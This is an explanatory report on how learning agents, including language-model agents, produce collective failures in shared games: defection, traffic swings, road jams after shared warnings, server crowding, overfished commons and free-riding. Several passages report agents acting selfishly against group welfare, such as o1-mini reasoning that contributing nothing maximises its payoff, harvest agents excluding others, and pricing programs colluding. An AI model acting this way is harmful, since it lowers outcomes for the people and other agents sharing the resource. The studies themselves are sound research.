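A learning program can end up in as bad a position as shoppers in a rush, but without their expectations about what others will do. It tries actions and repeats the ones that earned it more reward. When several programs do this at once, each for its own reward, they may learn to defect against each other or to use up a resource they all need. They can also fail when their interests hardly conflict, because each is trying to learn about others that keep changing.

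### Independent learning

The simplest way to train several agents is to give each one a learning method designed for a single agent. Q-learning is a common choice. The agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward it will eventually get from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, it moves this estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward it has just received and the discounted value of the best action in the new situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally explores by choosing at random.

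These estimates can settle if the agent is alone in a world with fixed rules, but they may not if other agents are learning too. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose the other agent cooperates with probability *q*. Cooperating then earns an average of 3*q*, and defecting earns 1 + 4*q*. If *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 during training, the value of defecting falls from 3 to 1.4, even though the game's payoffs haven't changed.

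In general, the probability that agent *i*'s action *a_i* leads from situation *s* to situation *s*′ at time *t* is

*P_i^t*(*s*′ | *s*, *a_i*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a_i*, *a_−i*) · Π *π_j^t*(*a_j* | *s*),

where the sum runs over everything the other agents might do, and the product gives the probability that they do it. The first factor contains the fixed rules of the environment, and the second changes whenever another agent learns. Yamaguchi calls this movement "kernel drift". It is especially awkward for programs that learn from stored experience, because the stored rounds show how the other agents used to behave.

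One agent's exploration can also invalidate another's good policy, according to a result by Laurent and colleagues that Ritz, Ratke and colleagues (2021) mention in *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Designers still use independent learning because it scales better than methods that pool all agents' observations and actions during training.

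### The pull towards defection

Kernel drift is not what makes learners defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The rewards are enough. Let an agent cooperate with probability *p* while the other cooperates with probability *q*. Its expected payoff is

3*pq* + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*.

The slope of this payoff in *p* is −1 − *q*, which lies between −1 and −2, so an agent that adjusts *p* to raise its own payoff always lowers *p*, whatever the other agent does. The two payoffs add up to 2 + 3*p* + 3*q* − 2*pq*. The slope of this total in *p* is 3 − 2*q*, which is at least 1, so each step that raises the agent's own payoff reduces the total.

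Suppose both agents start by cooperating half the time, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.25. If one of them lowers its probability of cooperating to 0.4, its payoff rises by 0.15. But the other agent learns to do the same, which lowers the first agent's payoff by 0.36, and both end the step with 2.04. They repeat this until neither cooperates and each gets 1, and faster or steadier learning would only bring them to that outcome sooner.

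### Repetition and memory

The outcome can be different if the same two agents meet repeatedly and remember the previous round. In tit for tat, an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last action. An agent that defects once against such a partner gets 5 now and 0 in the next round, when it cooperates again while the partner copies its defection. Cooperating in both rounds brings 3 each time. With a discount factor *γ*, cooperating is better if 3 + 3*γ* > 5, or *γ* > 2/3. An agent that gives enough weight to future rewards therefore has a selfish reason to cooperate.

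However, a partner must first learn to play tit for tat. Suppose a partner is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, by an amount *k*. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 + *q* now, but raises the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by *k*, for an expected gain of *γk*(4 − *p*). If both agents cooperate half the time and *γ* is 0.95, the gain exceeds the loss only when *k* is above 0.45. Untrained agents act almost at random, so *k* starts near zero and both learn to defect.

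Once both agents nearly always defect, a *k* of only about 0.26 would be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. But by then, neither agent cooperates often enough to learn how the other would respond.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues reported that two ordinary learners that remembered the last round ended up close to mutual defection. When each learner accounted for how its behaviour would affect the other's next learning step, the pair mostly learned something like tit for tat. Ordinary learners can also learn to cooperate, as the colluding pricing programs described earlier did.

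### Games with many steps

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing an action labelled "cooperate". Whether a fisherman cooperates depends instead on hundreds of decisions about where to go and what to catch. An agent in his position has to learn how to fish while it learns how to treat the other agents.

Joel Leibo and colleagues named games of this kind "sequential social dilemmas" in 2017. In their game Gathering, two agents earned one point for each apple they collected on a small grid, and the apples grew back after a while. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a fixed time. Firing earned no points itself, but it left the shooter alone with the apples. The agents, which learned independently, mostly collected peacefully when apples were plentiful and fired more when apples were scarce.

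In Wolfpack, two hunters chased a prey, and both received a reward if they were close together when it was captured. Larger rewards for joint captures led to more cooperation. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. A plausible explanation is that larger networks make it easier to learn complicated behaviour, which is aiming a beam in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

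To check that a game was a dilemma, Leibo and colleagues played peaceful and aggressive agents from different training runs against each other and put the average rewards in a two-by-two table. They needed the payoffs because seeing two programs shoot at each other isn't enough to tell whether both would have done better in peace.

Perolat and colleagues extended the idea to a larger group in the same year. In their game, apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby, and a patch that the agents had stripped bare never recovered. Early in training, the agents collected too inefficiently to do much harm. Then they became efficient and emptied the patches, and everyone's reward fell. Later, they learned to use a beam that removed others for a short time. With fewer agents collecting at any moment, the apples lasted longer. On maps with patches that were easy to guard, some agents kept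 the others out and collected far more than those they excluded.

The later recovery came from agents excluding others rather than from restraint. Exclusion raised total reward above its level during the tragedy in the middle of training, so results measured at that point would have suggested a worse final outcome than the agents reached. Exclusion also left some agents with very little.

### Predators that may exhaust their prey

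The lone shark described earlier learned to spare the last fish until there were more. Ritz and colleagues asked whether predators would still do this if others could take the fish first. They trained up to three predators, each with its own learning program. A predator earned 10 points for a catch, or an equal share of the 10 if others were close by. It earned nothing for sparing fish. Fish reproduced when no predator was near. In some versions, a predator that caught too little starved.

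In a demonstration with two predators and at most six fish, the predators could hardly hunt at first, and all six fish survived. Later in training, the predators hunted well and left no fish. Finally, they learned to keep about two fish alive until the end of the episode. At the same time, they went from always moving at full speed to mixing fast hunting with waiting.

The empty tank in the second stage is only weak evidence of a tragedy of the commons, because a predator with no rivals would also empty the tank if it had learned to hunt but not yet to wait. The third stage is more informative, since by then the predators could probably have caught the remaining fish.

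Ritz and colleagues suggest that a predator learns to avoid wiping out the fish because it loses its future reward when the last one disappears, no matter who eats it. This explains why extinction is bad for each predator, but not fully why one would hold back when another might not. The number of predators probably matters, though the experiments included no more than three. Suppose each catch is worth 10 points and sparing a fish leads to six more catches, which the predators share equally. A lone predator would give up 10 points to gain 60, and one of a pair would gain 30, but one of ten would gain only 6.

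The predators did not learn to keep a herd of fish when there were few fish at the start and the predators had little time before starving. A predator that will die in 200 steps does not benefit from fish that hatch after that, so this result reflects the short-sightedness that the environment imposes as much as it reflects competition.

Speed also mattered. Among slow predators with 500 steps to make their first catch, 96 per cent of episodes ended in failure, usually meaning they had caught nothing. With 1,500 steps, only 6 per cent failed. Some of the apparent collapse under pressure is therefore just a lack of time to learn.

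The predators also learned to hunt together when one alone could rarely succeed. When trials began with five fish, the slowest predators made 97 per cent of their catches jointly, and the fastest made 40 per cent. In the trials with three predators, all three took part in at most 59 per cent of catches. Ritz and colleagues expected the predators to stun each other more often when fish were scarce, as Leibo's agents had fired more when apples were scarce, but found no significant link. Scarcity therefore does not reliably make learners aggressive, even when the rewards are similar.

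### When learning does no worse than equilibrium

Simulations like these cover one environment at a time. For some learning methods there is a general guarantee, which depends on regret. An agent's regret is the difference between the total cost of what it did and the total cost it would have had with the best single fixed action, given what the others did:

*R_T* = Σ *c_t*(*a_t*) − min_*a* Σ *c_t*(*a*),

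where *c_t*(*a*) is the cost of action *a* in round *t*, and both sums run over *T* rounds. Under no-regret learning, the average *R_T*/*T* falls to zero or below in the long run. The agents need not reach an equilibrium, and their behaviour may keep changing for ever.

In 2008, Avrim Blum and colleagues studied the ratio of the worst average cost that such learners can have to the lowest possible cost, and named this ratio the price of total anarchy. Tim Roughgarden then showed why it often has the same upper limit as the ordinary price of anarchy. His argument uses the smooth games from the section on measurement. Let *s* be the optimal joint choice and *t* the joint choice in a given round.

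1. Because an agent has no regret, its average cost is at most what it would have paid by always playing its part in *s*, apart from an amount that shrinks to zero.
2. Adding up the agents, the average total cost is at most the average of a sum in which each agent in turn switches alone to its part in *s*.
3. In a smooth game, that sum is never more than *λC*(*s*) + *μC*(*t*) in any round.
4. The average of *C*(*t*) is therefore at most *λC*(*s*) plus *μ* times itself, which means that it is at most *λ*/(1 − *μ*) times the optimum.

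This is the same limit as for equilibria, so the bounds of 5/2 and 4/3 for congestion games with linear delays carry over.

The guarantee limits the loss but does not remove it. In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting would have earned an agent at least one point more in every round in which it cooperated. Its average regret is therefore at least the share of rounds in which it cooperates, so an agent without regret must almost stop cooperating. Two such agents end up with a third of the welfare they could have had. Regret is calculated with the other agent's actions held fixed, so it leaves out how the other agent would have responded to different behaviour, and tit for tat relies on that response.

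The guarantee does not cover some plausible learners, because they have regret. One example is the 100 drivers who all switched between the north and south roads every day. If just one of them had always taken the north road, that driver's trip would have taken 100 minutes one day and one minute the next, an average of 50.5 minutes instead of 100.

### Learning steps that are too large

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, proved that a standard learning method can drive traffic into such swings. Under the method, called multiplicative weights, every driver keeps a weight for each road and chooses roads in proportion to their weights. After each trip, the weight of a road shrinks by a fraction *ε* for every minute that the road took, including roads the driver did not use. If a share *x* of drivers took the first road today, the share tomorrow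 is

*x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) · e^(*a*(*x* − *b*))),

where *b* is the share at equilibrium. The number *a* grows with the amount of traffic and with the learning step *ε*.

For two identical roads, traffic settles at an even split if *a* is at most 8. Above 8, it ends up alternating between two uneven splits from almost any starting point. For the 100 drivers, whose trips take as many minutes as there are cars on the road, *a* reaches 8 when *ε* is just under 4 per cent. The table gives the formula's results for several steps, treating traffic as a continuous flow.

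| Learning step *ε* | Drivers on the north road, on alternate days | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50 and 50 | 50 minutes |
| 4% | 38 and 62 | 53 minutes |
| 5% | 13 and 87 | 77 minutes |
| 6% | 6 and 94 | 88 minutes |
| 10% | about 1 and 99 | 99 minutes |

The price of anarchy is 1 throughout, but with steps of 4 per cent or more the drivers do not settle at the equilibrium. The drivers on the crowded road all move a little too far towards the empty one at the same time, and the next day they overshoot in the other direction. As *a* grows, the average cost approaches twice the optimum, which is the worst possible result on these roads.

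If the roads differ so that the equilibrium puts 70 per cent of drivers on one of them, traffic stops settling once *a* passes about 9.5. With more traffic, the split between the roads repeats every two days, then every four, and eventually becomes chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues use "chaotic" to mean that many starting splits lead to paths that repeatedly come close together and separate again. A tiny error in measuring today's traffic can therefore ruin a forecast.

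Even in the chaotic case, the average share on each road is exactly the equilibrium share, so a city could not detect the problem from annual traffic counts alone. The extra travel time depends on how much the shares vary from day to day, since average travel time divided by the optimum equals 1 + Var(*x*) / (*b*(1 − *b*)).

These findings are consistent with the no-regret guarantee, because multiplicative weights removes regret only if the learning step shrinks over time, and Chotibut and colleagues keep it fixed. They also show that a shrinking step may not help in practice. With enough drivers, the bad period before the guarantee takes effect can be arbitrarily long, and if the number of drivers slowly rises, that period can last forever.

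How much this matters for real traffic depends on whether road capacity grows with the number of drivers. In the model the roads stay the same, so more drivers mean longer trips and hence larger reactions. If a city widened its roads enough to keep travel times constant as it grew, *a* would not change. Real commuters also differ in how they respond, so the result is more worrying for fleets of identical programs that all update from the same data.

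Making the drivers more considerate would not help. Suppose they counted the delay they cause others as well as their own. On these roads the two delays are equal, so drivers would count twice as much delay on each road and react twice as strongly. Considerate drivers with a learning step of 3 per cent would swing between the roads almost as wildly as selfish drivers with a step of 6 per cent.

### Exploration in Braess's network

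Converging to an equilibrium does not help agents when the equilibrium itself is bad. Gemp and colleagues trained drivers to adjust their routes by gradient descent, changing them step by step to shorten their own trips. The drivers came close to the best possible travel time without the link between A and B, but settled at the bad equilibrium when the link was included.

Random exploration can reduce the loss in this network. In one version, each narrow stretch takes *x* hours when a share *x* of drivers is on it, and each wide stretch always takes one hour. If everyone uses the link, the trip takes two hours. If drivers split evenly between the two old routes, it takes one and a half hours.

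Now suppose that all drivers prefer the link but choose one of the three routes at random on a fraction *ε* of days. The average trip then takes

2 − 2*ε*/3 + 2*ε*²/9 hours.

The average trip takes 2 hours when drivers never explore, 1.94 hours when they explore on one day in ten, and 1.72 hours when they explore every other day. If drivers always chose at random, it would take 1.56 hours, close to the optimum. Exploration benefits other drivers, as the mistakes of the less informed players did in the laboratory, so drivers who care only about their own trips will want to explore less than would be good for the group.

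In *Counter-intuitive effects of q-learning exploration in a congestion dilemma* (2024), Cesare Carissimo studied how exploration affects Q-learners in this setting. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) points out that all three routes take two hours when everyone uses the link, so agents at the equilibrium are indifferent between them. Small errors in their estimates may then also send some of them back to the old routes.

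Designers often remove this effect unintentionally by reducing exploration during training so that agents end up using what they have learned. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), for example, the Q-learners' exploration rate falls to zero within 10,000 steps. By the formula above, drivers who still preferred the link at that point would again take two hours each.

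### Automated vehicles that learn routes

Automated vehicles could bring independent learning onto real roads. Psarou (2026), in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes a series of simulations of this. The first network had two routes that cross, and vehicles on the shorter route had to give way to those on the longer one. Simulated human drivers learned their routes first and settled into a Wardrop equilibrium. Automated vehicles then replaced some of them and learned from scratch, each choosing a route every day, usually with the aim of minimising its own travel time.

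Psarou and her colleagues tried seven learning methods, some independent and some that share information between agents during training. Some never found the best solution, and others found it only after several years of simulated commuting. In the meantime, travel times rose for both human drivers and automated vehicles.

More realistic conditions made learning harder. When departure times varied from day to day and the human drivers also adapted, the vehicles failed to reach the best solution on the two routes even after extensive training. They also failed on a network based on the streets of Ingolstadt, Germany, where travel times kept fluctuating.

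In the two-route network, the delay is a loss outside equilibrium that arises because vehicles learn slowly among others who are also learning. Each vehicle minimises its own travel time, but the solution that is best for the individual vehicles is also best for the whole system, so a fully trained vehicle would have no reason to reduce total welfare. In a network based on the French town of Saint-Arnoult, these two solutions differ, so some of the loss there may come from self-interest. Consistent with this, a reward that also counted the delay to others reduced total travel time, and more than half of the automated vehicles had shorter trips themselves.

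Manufacturers choose the reward for their automated vehicles. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, replaced a third of the human drivers in a simulated city with automated vehicles and varied the vehicles' behaviour by changing their rewards. The effect on everyone else varied greatly with the behaviour. A forecast of how automated vehicles will affect traffic should therefore specify the vehicles' reward.

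Training the vehicles in a simulator before they reach the road would avoid years of bad commutes, but it would require an accurate model of how people choose routes. Psarou, Akman and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, that nobody has such a model and that people would respond to the vehicles unpredictably.

The warning is based on the assumption that many vehicles will learn their routes at the same time by trial and error. A company might instead plan routes for its whole fleet from live traffic data, as navigation services already do. A vehicle with data on current delays has much less to learn, so this would avoid the slow training but not the equilibrium losses in a network like Braess's.

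### Coordinated, fragile and jammed regimes

Yamaguchi found three regimes, one coordinated, one fragile and one jammed. Agents moved around a square grid between 8 and 32 cells wide and had to reach a single goal. They filled between 3 and 50 per cent of the cells. Each agent lost 0.005 points per step and gained one point on reaching the goal. A run counted as a success only if every agent reached the goal.

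Sixteen agents on a grid 16 cells wide quickly learned stable coordination. Eighteen agents on a grid 24 cells wide repeatedly learned to arrive together and then lost the ability. With 144 agents on that larger grid, hardly any run succeeded. Crowding only partly explains these results, because the unstable group of 18 had more space per agent than the stable group of 16.

Yamaguchi attributes the fragile regime to kernel drift, which keeps disrupting what the agents have learned. In the jammed regime, drift was weaker, but the learning updates became so noisy that coordination never recovered. To test the role of drift, Yamaguchi removed the label that identified each agent, so that all agents would act alike in the same situation. The three regimes disappeared, and the success rate no longer depended on crowding. Small differences between agents therefore seem necessary for the regimes.

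The jam is mainly a failure of learning and coordination, so it does not qualify as non-cooperative emergence. Little in the rewards sets these agents against each other, because they share one goal and an agent that reaches it does not use it up. They may compete slightly to reach it in time, since an episode ends once their combined reward reaches 80 per cent of their number, which can leave the slowest without their point. But agents trained to maximise the combined reward would have the same trouble finding the goal and getting past each other. These agents are also not fully independent, since they share one neural network trained on their pooled experience.

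The boundaries between the regimes also depend on which grids Yamaguchi chose, because a setting counted as successful or stable if it scored above the 60th percentile of the 19 settings tested. All the agents trained for at most 1,500 episodes, although a single goal is much harder to find on a large grid. If the 80 per cent rule also applied to Yamaguchi's measure of success, it would have made complete success harder to record in large groups. Longer training on the large grids would help distinguish agents that cannot coordinate from agents that had not yet found the goal.

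## Language-model agents that share roads and resources

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to reply to written prompts. Developers can turn one into an agent by describing a situation in the prompt and asking for an action, such as which road to take. The agents in the previous section needed many rounds of reward before they behaved sensibly. A language-model agent can use the description to choose an action in the first round, but it learns from later rounds only if the prompt includes a record of them.

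Many of these agents may be copies of a few models. Copies of the same model tend to draw the same conclusion from a traffic report, while two human commuters can draw opposite ones. As a result, a choice that would be good for one agent can be bad when fifty agents all make it.

### One warning on two roads

Ezaki and colleagues gave the same commuting game to groups of people and to 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Drivers choose between two identical roads, and if *n* of *N* drivers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, or 60 at an even split. The human groups stayed close to an even split.

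The first day's routes were random. After that, each agent's daily prompt contained the rules, the roads it had taken and its travel times over the last five days, and one of four traffic broadcasts. The prompt also included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react. The researchers ran each version ten times, for 60 days each time.

| Broadcast | What the agents did | Average trip |
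|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly all changed roads every day | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | About two thirds changed roads each day | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | Stayed fairly close to an even split | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers might follow it | About 96 per cent used the same road day after day | 95 minutes |

Drivers who chose a road by coin toss would have averaged 60.8 minutes. Without a broadcast, the agents swung between the roads like the 100 drivers in the first section. With the warning, they avoided the recommended road. It stayed almost empty, so the next broadcast recommended it again with the same warning. The researchers extended these ten runs to day 100, and the jam lasted in all of them.

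Any agent in the jam could have shortened its trip if it alone had switched roads. When 47 agents use one road and three use the other, the trip on the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched would be the fourth on the other road and need 26.4 minutes, saving almost 69 minutes. Few agents switched, and those that did soon went back. In groups of 20 agents with the same warning, an agent changed roads after 3 per cent of its slow days on average, and after every fast day. An agent that learned from rewards would tend to switch after slow days and stay after fast ones.

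The agents also gave a one-sentence reason for each choice. In one run with the warning, 89 per cent of these reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This fits the idea that the agents avoided a crowd that never came, although a model's stated reason may not describe how it reached its answer.

The agents responded more to the current message than to habit. When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times on day 31, at least 96 per cent of the agents immediately chose the empty road, so the jam moved there. The swings shrank over the following days, and trips averaged about 70 minutes from day 36 to day 50. When the researchers instead introduced the warning on day 31, no agent took the recommended road that day.

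Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when everyone received travel times, 65 when five agents received the warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. About 70 per cent of agents with travel times chose the road that had previously been less crowded, compared with 4 per cent of those with the warning. If those rates held, warning 30 per cent of the agents would split the group about evenly between the two roads.

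### Other models and more reasoning

Some language models can write out intermediate steps, called reasoning, before they answer. GPT-5.4-mini did not do this in the main experiment. Ezaki and colleagues later ran the game with reasoning switched on, and with GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model. The table shows averages over five runs with the warning.

| Model | Reasoning | Agents on the recommended road | Average trip |
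|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | 6% | 91.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Low | 26% | 70.0 minutes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Medium | 21% | 74.7 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 19% | 78.4 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna | Medium (its default) | 7% | 89.5 minutes |

Reasoning broke up the lasting jam with the older model but caused one with the newer model. When Luna used reasoning, the tip alone, without the warning, led to trips of 92.4 minutes, perhaps because the model inferred that others might follow the tip.

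Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google reacted less strongly. The warning roughly halved the share of agents on the recommended road, from about a quarter to 13 per cent, but lengthened the average trip by only three to five minutes. With GPT-5.4-mini, one paraphrase of the warning still produced a jam, while another reduced the average trip to 83 minutes. The experiment is good evidence that a shared warning can push copies of a model in the same direction, but the size of the loss depends on the model, its settings and the exact wording of the message.

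### People and agents on the same roads

Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with the warning, while groups of 20 GPT-5.4-mini agents averaged 96. People varied much more than the agents did. Some usually followed the tip, others usually avoided it, and on average they followed it about half the time. Of 100 agents, 98 followed it on fewer than one day in ten, compared with 11 of 120 people. The comparison is not quite fair, because people received a bonus for short trips and their instructions did not ask them to think about other drivers' reactions.

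Ezaki and colleagues then ran 24 mixed groups of 20, all with the warning.

| Agents in the group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

The more agents there were, the more often people took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, people did so 91 per cent of the time. If all 15 agents take one road, the five people help the group most by taking the other. The agents' trip then takes 80 minutes and the people's takes 40, which gives an average of 70, very close to the observed average. People did this without knowing how many agents they faced. On average, they guessed that agents made up 63 per cent of the group when the true share was 25 per cent, and 69 per cent when it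 was 75 per cent.

A city that looked only at the group average would miss this difference. If people used agents like these to choose for them, those who delegated would bear the extra travel time and those who chose for themselves would benefit. But the experiment assigned travel times to players in a game, so it doesn't show that this happens to real customers.

### Why self-interest does not explain the jam

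In the two-road jam, the agents' interests barely conflict, because an even split between the roads is both the equilibrium and the optimum. The jam still looks like non-cooperative emergence because each agent chooses for its own commute, none intends the jam, and they all lose time.

When 47 agents are on one road and three are on the other, an agent that leaves the crowded road saves itself 68.8 minutes. The 46 agents still on the crowded road save 1.6 minutes each, and the three already on the other road lose 1.6 minutes each, so the other agents also save a net 68.8 minutes. Both a selfish agent and a considerate one would therefore switch if they knew what the others were about to do.

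With the wrong forecast, a self-interested agent and one that cares about other drivers would both stay off the recommended road. An agent that expects 40 of the other 49 to follow the tip would expect a trip of 85.6 minutes on that road and 36 on the other. Joining the expected crowd would also delay more drivers, so caring about them would only strengthen the case for staying off it. The loss arises outside equilibrium, from a false expectation that the agents seem to share, and it fails the test of whether self-interest is the cause. Phan's definition also describes agents that act "regardless of others", whereas most of these agents' stated reasons are about other drivers.

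On the two roads, the belief that others will follow the tip becomes false when enough agents act on it, whereas in a rush on a shop the belief that others will hoard comes true. Experience should therefore correct the agents' belief about the tip, and each agent had five days of its own slow trips in its prompt. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning made the evidence clearer, but it only shortened the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes.

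### Copies that crowd one server

Correct information can cause crowding too. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents sent jobs to two simulated servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine agents had one decision left, while server A could process six jobs and server B could process two. All nine agents received a true record that A had just completed a job.

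If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the servers complete min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2) jobs. Seven agents on A and two on B would complete eight jobs. Four of the five models tested (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) sent nearly every request to A and completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9.

Sending everyone to A is not an equilibrium, because an agent there has a six-in-nine chance of success and would be certain to succeed on B. One can therefore divide up the two jobs that most of these groups lost:

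| How the nine agents choose | Jobs completed on average |
|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns them | 8 |
| Each chooses A with the probability that is best for the group (74%) | 7.40 |
| Each chooses A with the equilibrium probability (81%) | 7.29 |
| All choose A | 6 |

About 0.6 of a job is lost because identical agents that cannot see each other's choices can only randomise. Self-interested agents playing the equilibrium would lose about 0.1 more. The remaining 1.3 jobs are lost because the agents did not play the equilibrium. The equilibrium figure assumes that the agents know how many competitors they have, which they did not in this test. But when the researchers told Luna and Haiku that nine agents were active, both still concentrated on A.

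A further test suggests that identical prompts are a cause. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. When all nine agents in a group had the same number, GPT-6.1 Sol completed an average of 5.1 jobs. When the researchers distributed the same numbers so that each agent in a group had a different one, it completed 7.25. The overall share of requests to A was almost the same in both cases, so the gain came from agents within each group making different choices. Gemini improved from 5.5 jobs to 7.25, but Haiku chose A whatever its number.

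Crowding also did no harm when Haiku's agents had only six jobs waiting or a second chance to choose. They still all picked A, but there was enough room or time to avoid a loss.

Even the format of shared information can determine whether copies of a model act alike. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle, told each one where the others were, and let it move forward, stay or move back. GPT-5.4-mini agents gathered in one place when they received a short numerical summary but not when they received a histogram. Claude agents did the reverse when each move was large. The agents had no goal, so gathering was neither good nor bad for them. But a designer who changes a report's format could unintentionally change how a group behaves.

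### Whether a mixture of models would help

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that using different models instead of similar ones can make crowding worse. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for only some of them. When fewer than about half could fit, a mixture of models that adjusted to past results overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population did. When there was more room, the mixture did better.

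This is weak evidence about current agents. Johnson used very small models such as GPT-2, which only predicted the next number in a sequence, and separate code turned the predictions into choices. The simplest population was nominally made up of identical models, but it was actually a set of independent coin tosses whose probability matched the resource's capacity. Real copies of a model would not have that probability built in and might not choose independently, so the result does not show that copies do better than a mixture of models.

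In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a similar game with language-model agents. The agents often did worse than coin tosses, and more capable ones overloaded the system more often. Johnson lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Shared fish

Other experiments give language-model agents a real conflict of interest. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced the best-known one, GovSim, in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version in which agents share a lake with up to 100 units of fish for at most 12 rounds. The fish they leave double before the next round, up to the limit of 100 units, and the stock collapses if it falls below five.

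Five agents could each take ten units of fish every round. If one takes 20 instead, only 40 remain, and the next round starts with 80 instead of 100. Suppose the agents then restore the stock by sharing the 20-unit shortfall equally. The agent that overfished gained ten units and loses four, while the other four lose 16 between them. Overfishing therefore leaves an agent six units better off unless the others retaliate.

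*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that Piatti and colleagues found that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences. The agents' greed was therefore mainly short-sightedness. The paper also reports that agents in a 2025 study by Willis and colleagues managed shared resources better when they explicitly considered the future. So although GovSim has the incentives of a social dilemma, its collapses alone are not evidence of self-interest. Tests with one agent per lake would help separate the effects of short-sightedness from those of competition.

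Researchers continue to use GovSim, though often with older models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, runs it with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a version in which five agents propose and vote on their own fishing rules. When fish were abundant, this raised the rate at which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed everyone, because no sharing rule could then keep all five alive.

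### Public goods and reasoning models

Self-interest is easier to identify in a public-goods game. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven agents 20 tokens each in every round. An agent could keep its tokens or put some into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. An agent that contributes *c_i* tokens then has

20 − *c_i* + 1.6 × Σ*c_j* / *N*,

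where *N* is the number of agents sharing the pool. When all seven share it, a contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to its owner and 1.37 to the others. Keeping everything is therefore the best choice for each agent, whatever the others do.

In each of 15 rounds, agents also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Where these were allowed, an agent could spend one token to reward another agent with one token or to punish it by taking away three. Each agent received another 20 tokens for this stage, so everyone would earn 52 per round if all contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

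| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 39.8 |

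Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. About half of o1-preview's contributions and more than two thirds of o1-mini's were five tokens or fewer. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. An agent maximising the group's total payoff would have contributed everything, so this loss does come from self-interest.

These results don't show that reasoning makes a model selfish, because the models differ in many other ways and o3-mini contributed more at higher levels of reasoning effort. At low and medium effort, it mostly gave about ten tokens regardless of what happened, which looks more like a fixed habit than free-riding. The experimenters also ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each. All the runs date from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

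Contributions are also a poor measure of welfare here. GPT-4o-mini contributed much more than o3-mini at low effort but earned less. At high effort, o3-mini earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed. Each punishment destroys four tokens, which can cancel out the benefit of cooperation.

### From laboratory games to deployed agents

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how similar reactions might destabilise an energy market. An optimistic forecast leads several trading programs to buy electricity, which raises the price slightly. Programs that follow price trends then buy too, and news reports about the rise attract more buyers. The price moves away from the cost of generation until a power-station failure or a wave of selling brings it down.

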